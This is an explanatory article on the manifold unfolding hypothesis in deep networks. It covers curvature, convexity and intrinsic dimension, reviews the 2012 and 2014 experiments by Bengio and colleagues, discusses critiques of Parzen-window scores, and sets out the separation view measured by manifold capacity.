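# Manifold unfolding in deep networks: flattened data, convex regions and interpolation in feature space

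## Manifolds, curvature and convexity

Natural data, such as photographs and speech, occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible inputs. According to the manifold unfolding hypothesis, a trained deep neural network maps this region, layer by layer, onto one that is flatter and more nearly convex, so that a point halfway between two examples inside the network also represents plausible data. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) proposed this in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* to explain why certain generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, gave better samples when the sampling ran in their deeper layers. Researchers still disagree about how far the hypothesis holds, partly because "flat", "convex", "low-dimensional" and "linearly separable" describe four different properties, and researchers often mistake evidence for one for evidence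 of another.

### The manifold hypothesis

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total, so it is one point in a 150,528-dimensional space. Photographs are rare in that space, and a random point looks like static. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) calls the space of natural images nonlinear because the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is a double exposure rather than a natural image.

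The manifold hypothesis is that data of this sort lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold inside the large space. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space up close, as the Earth's surface looks like a plane to someone standing on it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is two for the Earth's surface. Machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" loosely, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns, and real data need not be smooth in the mathematical sense.

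A well-known set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face is a simple example. Each picture has 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 4,096 numbers, but only the camera's position, in two directions, and the lighting vary across the set. Three numbers should therefore be enough to identify any picture.

Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of everyday photographs in advance, so researchers estimate it, usually from the distances between neighbouring data points. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a data point doubles the number of other points inside it if the data lie on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power *d* in *d* dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied such a method to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and got an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, depending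 on how many neighbours they used. They had also tested the method on artificial pictures from a generator with ten free inputs. The dimension of those pictures could not exceed ten, and the estimates settled around ten.

These estimates are uncertain. Most people take the intrinsic dimension of the face pictures to be three, but the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common neighbour-based estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension grows. The 43 for ImageNet is therefore probably a lower bound, though the true dimension could be well above 43 and still be far below the input dimension of 150,528.

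Schulte and Rügamer raise a more serious problem with comparing estimates of intrinsic dimension across the layers of a network. Nearly every layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map can squash a surface down to a curve but cannot make a curve fill out a surface, so the intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates do rise in the early layers of image classifiers and of language models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so they do not track the intrinsic dimension across layers.

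The manifold hypothesis is still controversial. The usual case for it, which Pope and colleagues repeat from an earlier textbook, is that every natural image has close neighbours reachable by small changes, such as a shift in brightness, and that random pixels almost never make a meaningful picture. Neither observation requires a single manifold. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets fit a collection of disconnected manifolds, with different intrinsic dimensions, better than one connected manifold. Disconnected pieces cannot together form a convex set, however flat each of them is, so the unfolding claim must either apply to each piece separately or include the further claim that the network closes the gaps.

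### Representations, encoders and decoders

A deep network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list is the layer's representation of the input. A layer with 1,000 units maps every input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional feature space. It also maps the data manifold into that space, where the manifold may have a quite different shape.

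An encoder is a network, or the first part of one, that maps an input *x* to a representation *f(x)*. A decoder *g* maps representations back to inputs. An autoencoder combines the two and trains them together to make *g(f(x))* close to *x*. When a model has a decoder or generator, its feature space is usually called the latent space. In classifiers and ordinary language models, the later layers compute a label or a next word from the representation instead of reconstructing the input, so these models have no decoder in this sense.

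With a decoder one can look at the unfolding claim directly. Ozair and Bengio (2014), in *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders*, write down the recipe. Take two training examples $x_1$ and $x_2$ and form

$$h_\alpha = \alpha f(x_1) + (1 - \alpha) f(x_2)$$

for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is linear interpolation between the two representations. Then decode each $h_\alpha$ and see what comes out. Ozair and Bengio take plausible pictures all along the line as a sign that the manifold "has become closer to a convex set". If *f* and *g* both leave their input unchanged, the same recipe gives back the double exposure.

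### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

Two kinds of curvature matter here, and a sheet of paper can show the difference. When the sheet is rolled into a scroll, a stiff card laid flat against it shows the tangent plane at the point of contact. The card tilts as it slides around the roll, and extrinsic curvature measures how fast the tangent plane tilts. *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (Psenka, Pai and colleagues, 2023) calls a manifold flat when this rate is zero at every point and in every direction. A connected flat manifold lies within a single plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart.

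Intrinsic curvature depends only on distances along the surface. Rolling a flat sheet of paper into a scroll changes none of these distances, so someone who could measure only along the paper would get the same results as before. The angles of a small triangle would still add up to 180 degrees. The scroll therefore has no intrinsic curvature, and one can unroll it without stretching it.

A sphere has intrinsic curvature. A path from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 in a flat triangle. Gauss proved in 1827 that bending a surface without stretching it never changes its intrinsic curvature, which is why every flat map of the Earth gets some distances wrong. A curve, such as a bent piece of string, can have extrinsic curvature but never intrinsic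 curvature.

Unfolding concerns extrinsic curvature. A rolled-up sheet of paper has the same internal geometry as a flat one, but a straight line between adjacent layers of the roll leaves the paper. A network also does not have to preserve distances, so it could flatten a patch of a sphere by stretching it, although stretching alone cannot flatten a complete sphere or a closed loop.

Psenka and colleagues point out that the straight chord between two points of a manifold rarely stays inside it, which makes it difficult to average examples. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. On the Earth's surface, it is a great-circle route.

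### A quarter circle

Suppose all the data lie on a quarter of a circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The average of the two endpoints is (0.5, 0.5), which is √0.5, or about 0.71, from the centre, so it lies about 0.29 inside the circle. If we describe each point by its angle instead, the endpoints are at 0 and 90 degrees. Their average is 45 degrees, which gives the point (0.71, 0.71) on the circle.

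The second calculation is a small example of manifold unfolding. The encoder maps a point to its angle, and the decoder maps an angle θ back to (cos θ, sin θ). In the one-dimensional feature space, the data fill the interval from 0 to 90, which is flat and convex. The encoder maps the geodesic between the endpoints, an arc of length 1.57, to a straight segment. In the original plane, the straight segment between the endpoints is a chord of length 1.41, which meets the data only at its two ends.

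The plain average misses the circle by more when the endpoints are farther apart. For two points 10 degrees apart, the midpoint lies only 0.004 inside the circle, and at small separations, halving the separation cuts this gap to about a quarter. Any smooth manifold looks flat between close neighbours, so an interpolation experiment can detect curvature only if its endpoints are far enough apart.

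### Four properties that come apart

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of some given points is the smallest convex set that contains them; for the quarter circle, it is the region between the arc and its chord. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) also uses a looser notion for curved spaces, called geodesic convexity. A region of a manifold is geodesically convex if, for any two of its points, at least one geodesic between them stays inside the region. The stretch of the quarter circle from 20 to 70 degrees is geodesically convex but not convex.

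A flat manifold need not be convex. A flat paper ring centered at the origin, with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, has no curvature of either kind. The points (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) both lie on it, but their midpoint is in the hole. The ring is therefore a counterexample to a theorem by Psenka and colleagues that, as they state it, says a flattened manifold is always convex. They argue that the geodesics of a flat manifold are straight lines and that a geodesic joins any two points of a compact, connected manifold, so the straight segment between any two points stays inside. This argument fails on the ring because the shortest path from one side to the other has to bend around the hole. A paper crescent is also flat but not convex, even though it has no hole. Flatness rules out bending in the surrounding space, but convexity also depends on the outline. The converse is true, since a convex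 set always fills out a piece of some plane or higher-dimensional counterpart and is therefore flat.

**Low intrinsic dimension but high linear dimension.** The linear dimension of a dataset is the number of straight directions needed to contain it. Researchers usually estimate it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. One common convention, used in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023), is to count the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. A winding curve can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension, which *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) illustrates with a spiral in ten-dimensional space. For a numerical example, let *t* run evenly from 0 to 360 degrees and take the point with the ten coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*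 and so on up to cos 5*t*, sin 5*t*. The single number *t* locates any point on this curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the variance is the same in all ten directions, so it takes nine of them to cover 90%.

Curves like this occur in real networks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model in which the number of characters in a line of text corresponds to a position along a curve that occupies a six-dimensional subspace. A low intrinsic dimension therefore does not imply flatness. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* compared dimension and curvature through the layers of an image classifier and found that they do not necessarily change together, as some earlier work had assumed they would.

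Linearly separable classes can still be curved. Two classes are linearly separable if a hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions, leaves one class on each side. Suppose the classes are two thin crescents with their tips pointing at each other across a gap. The upper one follows the top half of a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0.5), and the lower one is its mirror image below the horizontal axis, so the axis separates them. The midpoint between the upper crescent's tips, at (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), is the centre of the circle, one unit away from the nearest data. A classifier that divides the plane along the axis assigns that midpoint to the upper crescent's class even though it resembles nothing in the data. The classifier's decision region, meaning all the points it assigns to a class, is a half-plane and therefore convex, but the crescent of data inside it is not convex.

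This example depends on the gap. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (Li and Wang, 2023) uses the more familiar "two-moon" data, whose crescents interlock so that no straight line in the plane can separate them. The paper also describes a way of separating classes without flattening them. No straight line separates two concentric circles in the plane, but adding a third coordinate equal to x² + y² moves a circle of radius 1 to height 1 and a circle of radius 2 to height 4. A horizontal plane at height 2 then separates them, although each circle is as curved as before. Conversely, the two strokes of an X are each flat and convex, but no line separates them.

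A convex set can be high-dimensional. A solid ball in 100-dimensional space, for example, contains every line segment between its points, so linear interpolation never leaves it. It is also flat, and its intrinsic and linear dimensions are both 100. If a network spread its data out to fill such a ball, every midpoint would be plausible, but the representation would not be low-dimensional in either sense.

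### Three views of what networks do

In the unfolding view, from Bengio and colleagues, deeper layers flatten the data manifold and enlarge the share of the space that plausible data occupy, so straight lines between representations tend to stay among plausible data. In the separation view, the important change is that the classes become separable by hyperplanes, which can happen because each class's manifold shrinks and loses dimensions while remaining curved. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) supplies much of the theory and measurement for this view. In the useful-curvature view, defended in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a trained network keeps concepts on curves whose shape matters to its output, such as a loop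 for the days of the week and an open curve for ages. On this view, a straight path between two concepts leaves the curve and produces unnatural answers.

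## The unfolding view: depth flattens the data

The unfolding view began as an explanation of a sampling problem. Around 2012, many generative models produced new pictures with a Markov chain, a type of random walk. A program started from some picture and repeatedly made small random changes, favoring those that were more probable under the model. After enough steps, the chain should visit each kind of picture in proportion to its probability under the model, but in practice it often gets stuck on one kind.

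*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) compares the probable pictures to islands in a sea of improbable ones. Each island is a mode of the distribution and can be a whole manifold, such as all pictures of a handwritten 3. The chain takes small steps and seldom takes improbable ones. The chance of *N* improbable steps in a row shrinks exponentially with *N*, so it almost never crosses a wide stretch of sea. A chain that moves easily between modes is said to mix well.

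Mixing gets harder as the model gets better. Early in training, the model spreads its probability widely, including over the regions between modes, and the chain moves freely among blurred images. Later, the probability concentrates around the modes, and the chain has trouble moving between them. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes how this can stall the training of Boltzmann machines, a family of models whose training depends on samples from the model itself.

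The simplest member of that family is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, each either 0 or 1. Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, write the probability of a joint state as proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$, with the energy

$$E(v,h) = -b^\top v - c^\top h - v^\top W h$$

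Connections run only between the two layers, so the units in one layer are independent given the other layer. Blocked Gibbs sampling uses this to redraw all the hidden units at once, then all the visible units, and repeats. Each round explores only states near the current one. The usual remedy is tempering, which runs extra chains on smoothed copies of the distribution and swaps states between them. Bengio and colleagues instead asked what happens when the chain runs in a deeper layer.

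### The hypotheses of 2012

They made four linked conjectures. The mixing hypothesis is that Markov chains mix faster in the representation space of a deeper, successfully trained network. Their explanation, the disentangling hypothesis, is that deeper representations separate the underlying causes of a picture's appearance, such as the object, its pose and the lighting, into different features. They thought disentangling tends to flatten the manifolds near which the raw data concentrate (the unfolding hypothesis) and to enlarge the relative volume that probable points occupy (the volume-expansion hypothesis).

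Their main example is a "reverse video bit", a hypothetical feature of the representation that determines whether the picture is a negative. Switching it turns every pixel intensity *x* into 1 − *x*, so every mode in pixel space has a counterpart in negative. To get from one to the other, a chain in pixel space would have to flip most of the pixels together. The point halfway between them is uniform grey, since ½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ for any picture. In the representation, the chain only has to flip one bit. Similarly, a small move in the bits that encode the object's category changes nearly every pixel and still gives a probable picture.

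Disentangling can also make the data flat. If object, pose and lighting each have their own coordinates, and any value of one can occur with any value of the others, then the possible pictures fill a box in those coordinates, which is both flat and convex. Bengio and colleagues write that one could make any move "inside some bounds and convex constraints" and still reach a probable picture. They compare volume expansion to k-means clustering, which does best when its clusters have roughly equal weight, and to the brain's map of the body, which gives more area to the parts in heavier use. A good representation should likewise devote little of its space to configurations that never occur.

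This is why they took easier movement between modes as a sign of unfolding. A chain of small steps can get from one mode to another only if the improbable stretch between them is short, and a space that the data fill evenly has few improbable stretches. But the inference is loose, because mixing also improves if the gap between two modes narrows while each mode stays as curved as before. In the reverse-video example, the bit is either on or off, so the example doesn't show what a half-set bit would look like when decoded. Fast mixing is therefore better evidence for volume expansion than for flatness, and most of the evidence for flatness comes from their interpolation experiments.

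### Experiments on digits and faces

Bengio and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each with two hidden layers. A deep belief network is a stack of RBMs in which each RBM learns from the hidden activations of the one below. To draw a sample, one runs Gibbs sampling in the top RBM and then passes the result down to the pixels. The other model, the contractive autoencoder, computes features $h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx + b)$ and a reconstruction $r = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W^\top h + c)$. Its training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty

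$$\alpha \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right\rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared sensitivities of every feature to every pixel, times a constant. The penalty makes the features insensitive to any change in the input that reconstruction does not need. A chain for this model alternates between reconstructing the picture and adding noise in the directions to which the features still respond.

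The data were handwritten digits from MNIST (28 by 28 pixels) and faces from the Toronto Face Database (48 by 48 pixels). The autoencoders had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The deep belief networks had two layers of 1,024 units each for the digits, and layers of 512 and 1,024 units for the faces.

The chains behaved as the mixing hypothesis predicts. On the digits, a chain in the first layer of the deep belief network stayed on the same digit, while a chain in the second layer moved among the classes. On the faces, a chain in the second layer of the autoencoder moved from women to men within 25 samples, passing through various facial expressions, while the first layer produced poor images. Bengio and colleagues also counted the face classes each chain visited in 10, 20 or 100 samples. The deeper chains visited more classes, and the autoencoder mixed faster than the deep belief network.

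To put a number on sample quality, they drew 10,000 samples from each model, placed a small Gaussian bump on every sample, and averaged the bumps into a smooth density. This is a Parzen-window estimate:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{x'} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x',\, \sigma^2 I)$$

The score is the average log density that this estimate gives to real test pictures, so it is high when every test picture has samples near it. The table shows the scores and the error rates of a linear classifier given both the raw pixels and the features.

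| Representation | Score, digits | Score, faces | Errors, digits | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels only | – | – | 8.34% | 33.48% |
| Autoencoder, layer 1 | 67.7 | 592 | 1.97% | 25.44% |
| Autoencoder, layer 2 | 121.2 | 2,110 | 1.73% | 24.76% |
| Deep belief network, layer 1 | −243.9 | 604 | 1.62% | 26.85% |
| Deep belief network, layer 2 | 137.9 | 1,909 | 1.33% | 26.54% |

The interpolation experiments give more direct evidence about the shape of the data. Bengio and colleagues decoded the midpoint between a test picture and one of its neighbours at three levels: pixel space, the first layer and the second layer. The three results looked the same for the nearest neighbour, as expected for such a close pair, but differed for the 200th nearest. The pixel midpoint of two faces had two overlapping mouths, while the second-layer midpoint had one.

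They then drew whole lines between examples of different classes. In pixel space and in the first layer, the lines passed through patterns that resembled no real example. In the second layer, they write, "one almost jumps from a high-density region" of one class to another. This is good evidence that the low-probability gap between the classes has become narrow. It is weaker evidence that both classes lie on a single flat sheet, because there one would expect one digit to change gradually into the other.

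They computed midpoints between examples and their *k*-th nearest neighbours, with *k* from 1 to 500, and scored 500 midpoints for each value of *k* with the Parzen method. Midpoints from deeper layers scored better. In a separate experiment, they added Gaussian noise in random directions, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 5. Deeper layers again gave better pictures, but the scores were lower than for the midpoints. They read the midpoint result as support for both unfolding and volume expansion, and the noise result mostly as support for volume expansion.

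The noise comparison depends on scale. Noise of a given size disturbs a layer more when its examples lie close together, so a layer can look robust just because its examples are widely spaced. The midpoint experiment avoids this problem because a midpoint is halfway between its endpoints at any scale. But a decoder can produce a plausible picture from a point off the data manifold, so plausible midpoints alone do not prove flatness.

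Bengio and colleagues also raised an objection to their own view. If a chain passes easily between classes in the deeper layers, the classes must be close together there, and one might expect a classifier to confuse them. The error rates in the table fell instead. They attributed this to disentangling, in which each class's manifold is more unfolded and some units may specialize in particular classes, so two classes can be close together but still easy to separate.

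### Limits of the design

The comparison covers only three levels, the pixels and two hidden layers, which is too few to tell whether flattening continues, stops or reverses in a deeper network. It also involves different models, because the first-layer samples come from a model with one hidden layer and the second-layer samples come from a model with two, which has more parameters and more training. For the deep belief network on faces, the second layer is also twice as wide as the first.

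In the classifier experiment, the classifier had the raw pixels in every case and could give any added features zero weight, so adding features could not make the training examples harder to separate. The drop in errors shows that the features add useful information, but not that the classes are linearly separable in the second layer alone. On faces, the autoencoder improved by 0.7 percentage points from the first layer to the second, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each layer's figure.

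The Parzen score is the weakest part. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) explains that the score measures the sampling procedure as well as the model, because samples from a chain that mixes badly cover only part of the data. The −243.9 for the first layer of the deep belief network may come largely from a chain stuck on one digit. That would be consistent with the mixing hypothesis, but it would be little evidence about the shape of the representation.

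Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, found a more basic fault in the score. They sorted the MNIST training pictures into 10,000 clusters and built a model that can produce only the cluster averages. It scored 313, while real training pictures scored 243 and the second-layer models of 2012 scored 121 and 138. The clustering model gives zero probability to every other picture, so its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, yet it scored higher than the real data. A rise from 67.7 to 121.2 therefore does not establish that the second layer is the better model, although it agrees with how the samples look. The midpoint and noise experiments rely on the same score.

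Later work supports the mixing hypothesis independently of these scores. Desjardins, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Tempering*, turned it into a training method. They trained a stack of auxiliary models on top of an RBM, ran chains in all of them, and exchanged states between levels, so that the fast-mixing upper levels kept the RBM's own chain moving. According to Sekimoto and Yasuda, this matches ordinary tempering with fewer intermediate distributions. They also designed a chain that goes up the stack and back down in a single step, and it made long-distance moves more often than either Gibbs sampling or deep tempering. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) reports that a related method, stacked tempering, greatly speeds up sampling from trained models but is unsuitable for training them, because it requires training several models one after another.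 All these methods need upper-level distributions that a chain can cross quickly, but the upper levels don't have to be flat.

### Flatness as a training goal

In 2012 Bengio and colleagues thought they had observed flatness in models trained for other reasons, and by 2014 it had become an aim. *How Auto-Encoders Could Provide Credit Assignment in Deep Networks via Target Propagation* (Bengio, 2014) describes a generative network that starts with a simple distribution at the top, roughly uniform over one or several flat manifolds, and bends it layer by layer into the complicated distribution of the data. The encoder does the reverse and maps "a highly curved manifold into a flat one".

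The training criterion compares two ways of producing a pair of an input *x* and a representation *h*. One way is to take a real *x* and encode it, and the other is to draw *h* from the simple top-level distribution, called the prior, and decode it. Training reduces the mismatch between the two. When the encoder adds no noise, the part of the mismatch that training can change is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(x \mid h) + \log P(h)\right]$$

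The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards representations that are probable under the prior.

Bengio describes reconstruction and the prior as opposing forces on the encoder. Reconstruction is easiest when the training examples lie far apart, so it spreads them out as evenly as possible. The prior pulls them together into a few regions of high probability, and without the reconstruction term every example would end up at one or a few points. He expects the balance between the two to make the encoder contract the directions perpendicular to the data manifold, which carry no information about real data, and spread the examples evenly along the manifold. This would produce both the flatness and the volume expansion of the 2012 hypotheses.

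He considered reconstruction easy, given enough units, but thought it was hard to make the distribution simple, so he proposed that each layer should simplify it a little. A completely flat manifold needs no further nonlinear layers, since principal component analysis can model it. He also doubted that every dataset could be mapped to a single Gaussian cloud, because real data involve discrete factors and several disjoint manifolds. He preferred a prior whose independent factors could be discrete or continuous. He offered most of this as conjecture, still to be confirmed by proof or experiment.

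### Why a flat region is cheap to model

Ozair and Bengio worked out the case of discrete data, such as black-and-white pictures. The encoder *f* always gives the same code for the same input, so the probability of the code *f(x)* given *x* is 1. Multiplying *P(x)* by this 1 gives the joint probability of *x* and its code, which one can then split the other way round:

$$P(x) = P(x, f(x)) = P(x \mid f(x))\, P(f(x))$$

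Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(x) = \log P(x \mid f(x)) + \log P(f(x))$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, and the encoder gives four of them the code 0 and four the code 1. Each code has probability 1/2 and each picture has probability 1/4 given its code, so the product is 1/8, the probability of each picture. If every picture has its own code, the probability of a picture given its code is 1, and its full probability of 1/8 comes from the prior over codes.

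In a trained model, the decoder provides the first factor and the prior provides the second, and both are imperfect. The decoder may give *x* some probability under the wrong code. The model's total probability for *x* is the sum of *P(x|h)P(h)* over all codes *h*. The formula counts only the term for *h* = *f(x)*, so it can underestimate this total but never exceed it. Maximizing the formula is therefore a safe substitute for maximizing the likelihood. The formula equals the total exactly when the decoder gives *x* zero probability under every other code.

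Their prior is factorized, so it treats the units of the code as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Such a prior is easy to fit, by counting how often each unit is on, and easy to sample from without a Markov chain. But it fits badly when the units depend on one another. For example, suppose pictures of ten pixels are always all black or all white, with equal probability. Each pixel is black half the time, so a factorized model gives each of the 1,024 possible pictures a probability of 1/1,024. The two real pictures together get 0.2% of the probability, and the other 99.8% goes to pictures that never occur. If an encoder instead outputs the first pixel, followed by nine bits that record whether each other pixel differs from it, those nine bits are always 0, and the factorized prior gives each real picture a probability of 1/2. Ozair and Bengio would call the first bit a signal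 dimension and the other nine noise dimensions.

Curvature causes the same waste in continuous data. Suppose the data fill a thin band along a quarter circle, between radius 0.99 and radius 1, inside a unit square. A uniform distribution over the square, the simplest factorized prior that covers the band, puts only 1.6% of its probability on the band. In terms of angle and radius, the band is a rectangle, and a uniform prior over that rectangle puts all its probability on the data. Psenka and colleagues argue similarly that, with a Gaussian prior, most pictures decoded from random draws will fall outside the data if the encoded manifold is not convex.

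This argument requires more than flatness. A straight diagonal across the square is flat and convex, but a factorized prior over the two original coordinates still places nearly all its probability off the line. A rotation fixes this, whereas no linear map can remove curvature, which makes curvature the harder obstacle. A flat ring also fits a factorized prior poorly, because of its hole. Independence doesn't require convexity, however, since two independent on-off bits have a factorized distribution over four separate points. The training goal therefore rewards independence between units. A flat, convex, box-shaped region is one way to achieve that, and the natural one for continuous data.

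### What training on MNIST achieved

Ozair and Bengio tested the idea on black-and-white MNIST digits with codes of 500 binary units. Each unit outputs 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal from it. They therefore used the straight-through estimator, which applies the gradient for the binary output to the activation unchanged.

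Training still failed easily, because the quickest way to satisfy the prior is to give every picture the same code. The prior then predicts the code perfectly, but the code carries no information. To prevent this, they annealed the weight β on the prior term, starting it at zero so that the network first learned to reconstruct, then raising it gradually to 1. When β rose too fast, the network lost its ability to reconstruct. They also trained the deep version in stages, each an autoencoder on the codes from the previous stage. The early stages had a small weight on the prior and had to reconstruct almost perfectly, since later stages cannot recover information that earlier ones discard.

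The network with one hidden layer reached a test log-likelihood of −118.12, and a five-layer network made of two stacked autoencoders reached −114.29 (higher is better). The shallow network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but its samples were jumbles of pen strokes. Its codes did not fit the prior, so random draws from the prior gave the decoder codes unlike those it was trained on. The deep network's samples were much better, though some were not digits.

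They measured how much more independent the dimensions of the codes had become. Under a factorized model, describing a raw picture takes 297.6 bits, the code from the first encoder 56.9, and the code from the second 47.6. The average number of active bits fell from 102.1 to 20.1 and then 17.4. A measure of the total correlation between dimensions fell from 63.5 to 11.2 and then 9.4. The codes have fewer dimensions than the pictures, but that alone would lower this last measure only by a factor of about 1.6. Nearly all of the change happened in the first encoder, so these figures give only modest support to the idea that each layer contributes substantially.

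If both results describe the same network, its decoder also could not recover the pictures exactly from the simpler codes. The 47.6 bits are about 33 nats, the natural-logarithm units used for the likelihood, which leaves at least 81 of the 114 nats of loss to reconstruction.

Ozair and Bengio concluded that the results fit the idea of manifold unfolding, but the properties they measured were independence and sparsity. Their codes are strings of zeros and ones, and the midpoint of two different strings is not itself such a string, so convexity in the ordinary sense does not apply to them. Their findings are also in tension with the earlier account. *Deep Learning of Representations* attributes easy mixing to higher entropy, a more even spread of the data in deeper layers, while Ozair and Bengio report that the data end up in a much smaller volume. Both can be true if the data spread evenly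 over the few dimensions still in use and hardly vary in the rest.

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, pursued the same goal without the risk of collapse. Their network is invertible, so it loses no information, and they could train it on the exact likelihood to turn images into independent latent variables. Nijkamp, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *MCMC Should Mix*, returned to the original sampling problem by running a Markov chain in the latent space of such a network, where the distribution is close to a single Gaussian, and mapping the chain back to the data. On a test distribution of eight separate clusters, the chain moved freely among all eight, while chains that run directly in data space tend to stay in one mode. The network only squeezes the space between the clusters, which remain just as separate in the data, so here too a chain can mix well without showing anything about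 the curvature of the data manifold.

### The paper ball

The popular form of the unfolding view is an analogy from *Deep Learning with Python*, a widely read textbook, and it remains in the third edition (Watson and Chollet, 2025). The data manifold is like a crumpled ball of paper. Each layer of the network is like one movement of the hands, and together these movements smooth the sheet out. The book describes deep learning models as "mathematical machines for uncrumpling complicated manifolds of high-dimensional data".

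The image represents extrinsic curvature correctly, but it assumes a single sheet with no intrinsic curvature, whereas Bengio allowed for several disjoint manifolds. The textbook also applies the image to deep learning in general, including classifiers. The 2014 argument does not justify such broad use, because it depends on a prior that rewards simple codes, and the usual training objective for a classifier has no such term.

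## The separation view: networks pull classes apart without flattening them

The last layer of a classifier applies a linear rule to the representation, so the earlier layers only have to make the classes linearly separable. According to the separation view, training reliably does this but can leave each class as curved as it was.

The separation view takes its vocabulary from neuroscience. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked how the brain recognizes an object that almost never casts the same image on the retina twice. As a face's pose, position, size and lighting vary, the images it can produce form a curved surface, which they call an object manifold. The manifolds of two people, Joe and Sam, do not cross, but they lie together like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so no hyperplane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox call such manifolds tangled.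 The retinal signal contains the information needed to tell Joe from Sam, but a linear rule cannot use it in that form.

One can therefore test for untangling by fitting a linear classifier. DiCarlo and Cox describe recordings from about 200 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. A linear classifier could tell an object's category from the activity of these neurons even when the object's position and size changed. Nonlinear classifiers did only slightly better. Linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of the same number of neurons from the pathway's first cortical stage.

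This test measures only separability. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two populations of 500 neurons that both pass it. In one, the neurons respond only to identity, so each face's manifold collapses to a point. In the other, the neurons tolerate changes of pose only partly, and the manifolds become flat sheets, lined up so that a linear rule can recover pose as well as identity. DiCarlo and Cox preferred the flat sheets because they keep the pose information. The separation view uses the same test but does not include this preference.

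### How many classes a hyperplane can split

Cohen and colleagues measure separability with a quantity called manifold capacity. They give each of *P* object manifolds in a layer of *N* neurons one of two labels at random, and ask whether a hyperplane can separate the two groups. When *N* and *P* are large, such a hyperplane almost always exists if *P/N* is below a critical value, and almost never exists above it. This critical value, α, is the capacity, the number of classes per neuron that a hyperplane can split. Because the labels are random, the capacity describes the representation and does not depend on one particular task.

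If every manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, so 1,000 neurons can handle 2,000 objects. If each manifold is a set of *M* unrelated points, it falls to 2/*M*. Real classes lie between these limits, and Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky worked out the general case in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017). Near capacity, at most one point from each manifold or its convex hull fixes the position of the hyperplane. This "anchor point" moves as the labels and the other manifolds change. The effective radius *R* measures how far the anchor points range from the manifold's centre, relative to the typical distance between manifolds. The effective dimension *D* measures how many directions they spread over. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023) gives the usual approximation:

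$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

Capacity therefore rises when the manifolds shrink or lose dimensions. Correlation between their centres lowers it. If the centres form clusters, random labels will often split a cluster, which makes the manifolds harder to separate with a hyperplane.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 50 ImageNet classes at a time and 4,096 units from each layer. For AlexNet, they took the images that the network scored highest in each class. Across the layers, the effective dimension fell from above 80 to near 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these round numbers, the approximation gives a capacity that rises from 0.019 to 0.128, or from about 77 classes to 525 for 4,096 units. The smaller dimension alone would multiply the capacity by 4, and the smaller radius alone by 1.7. Cohen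 and colleagues also found that dimension mattered most. Correlations between the class centres fell too. Most of the gain in capacity came in the last layers.

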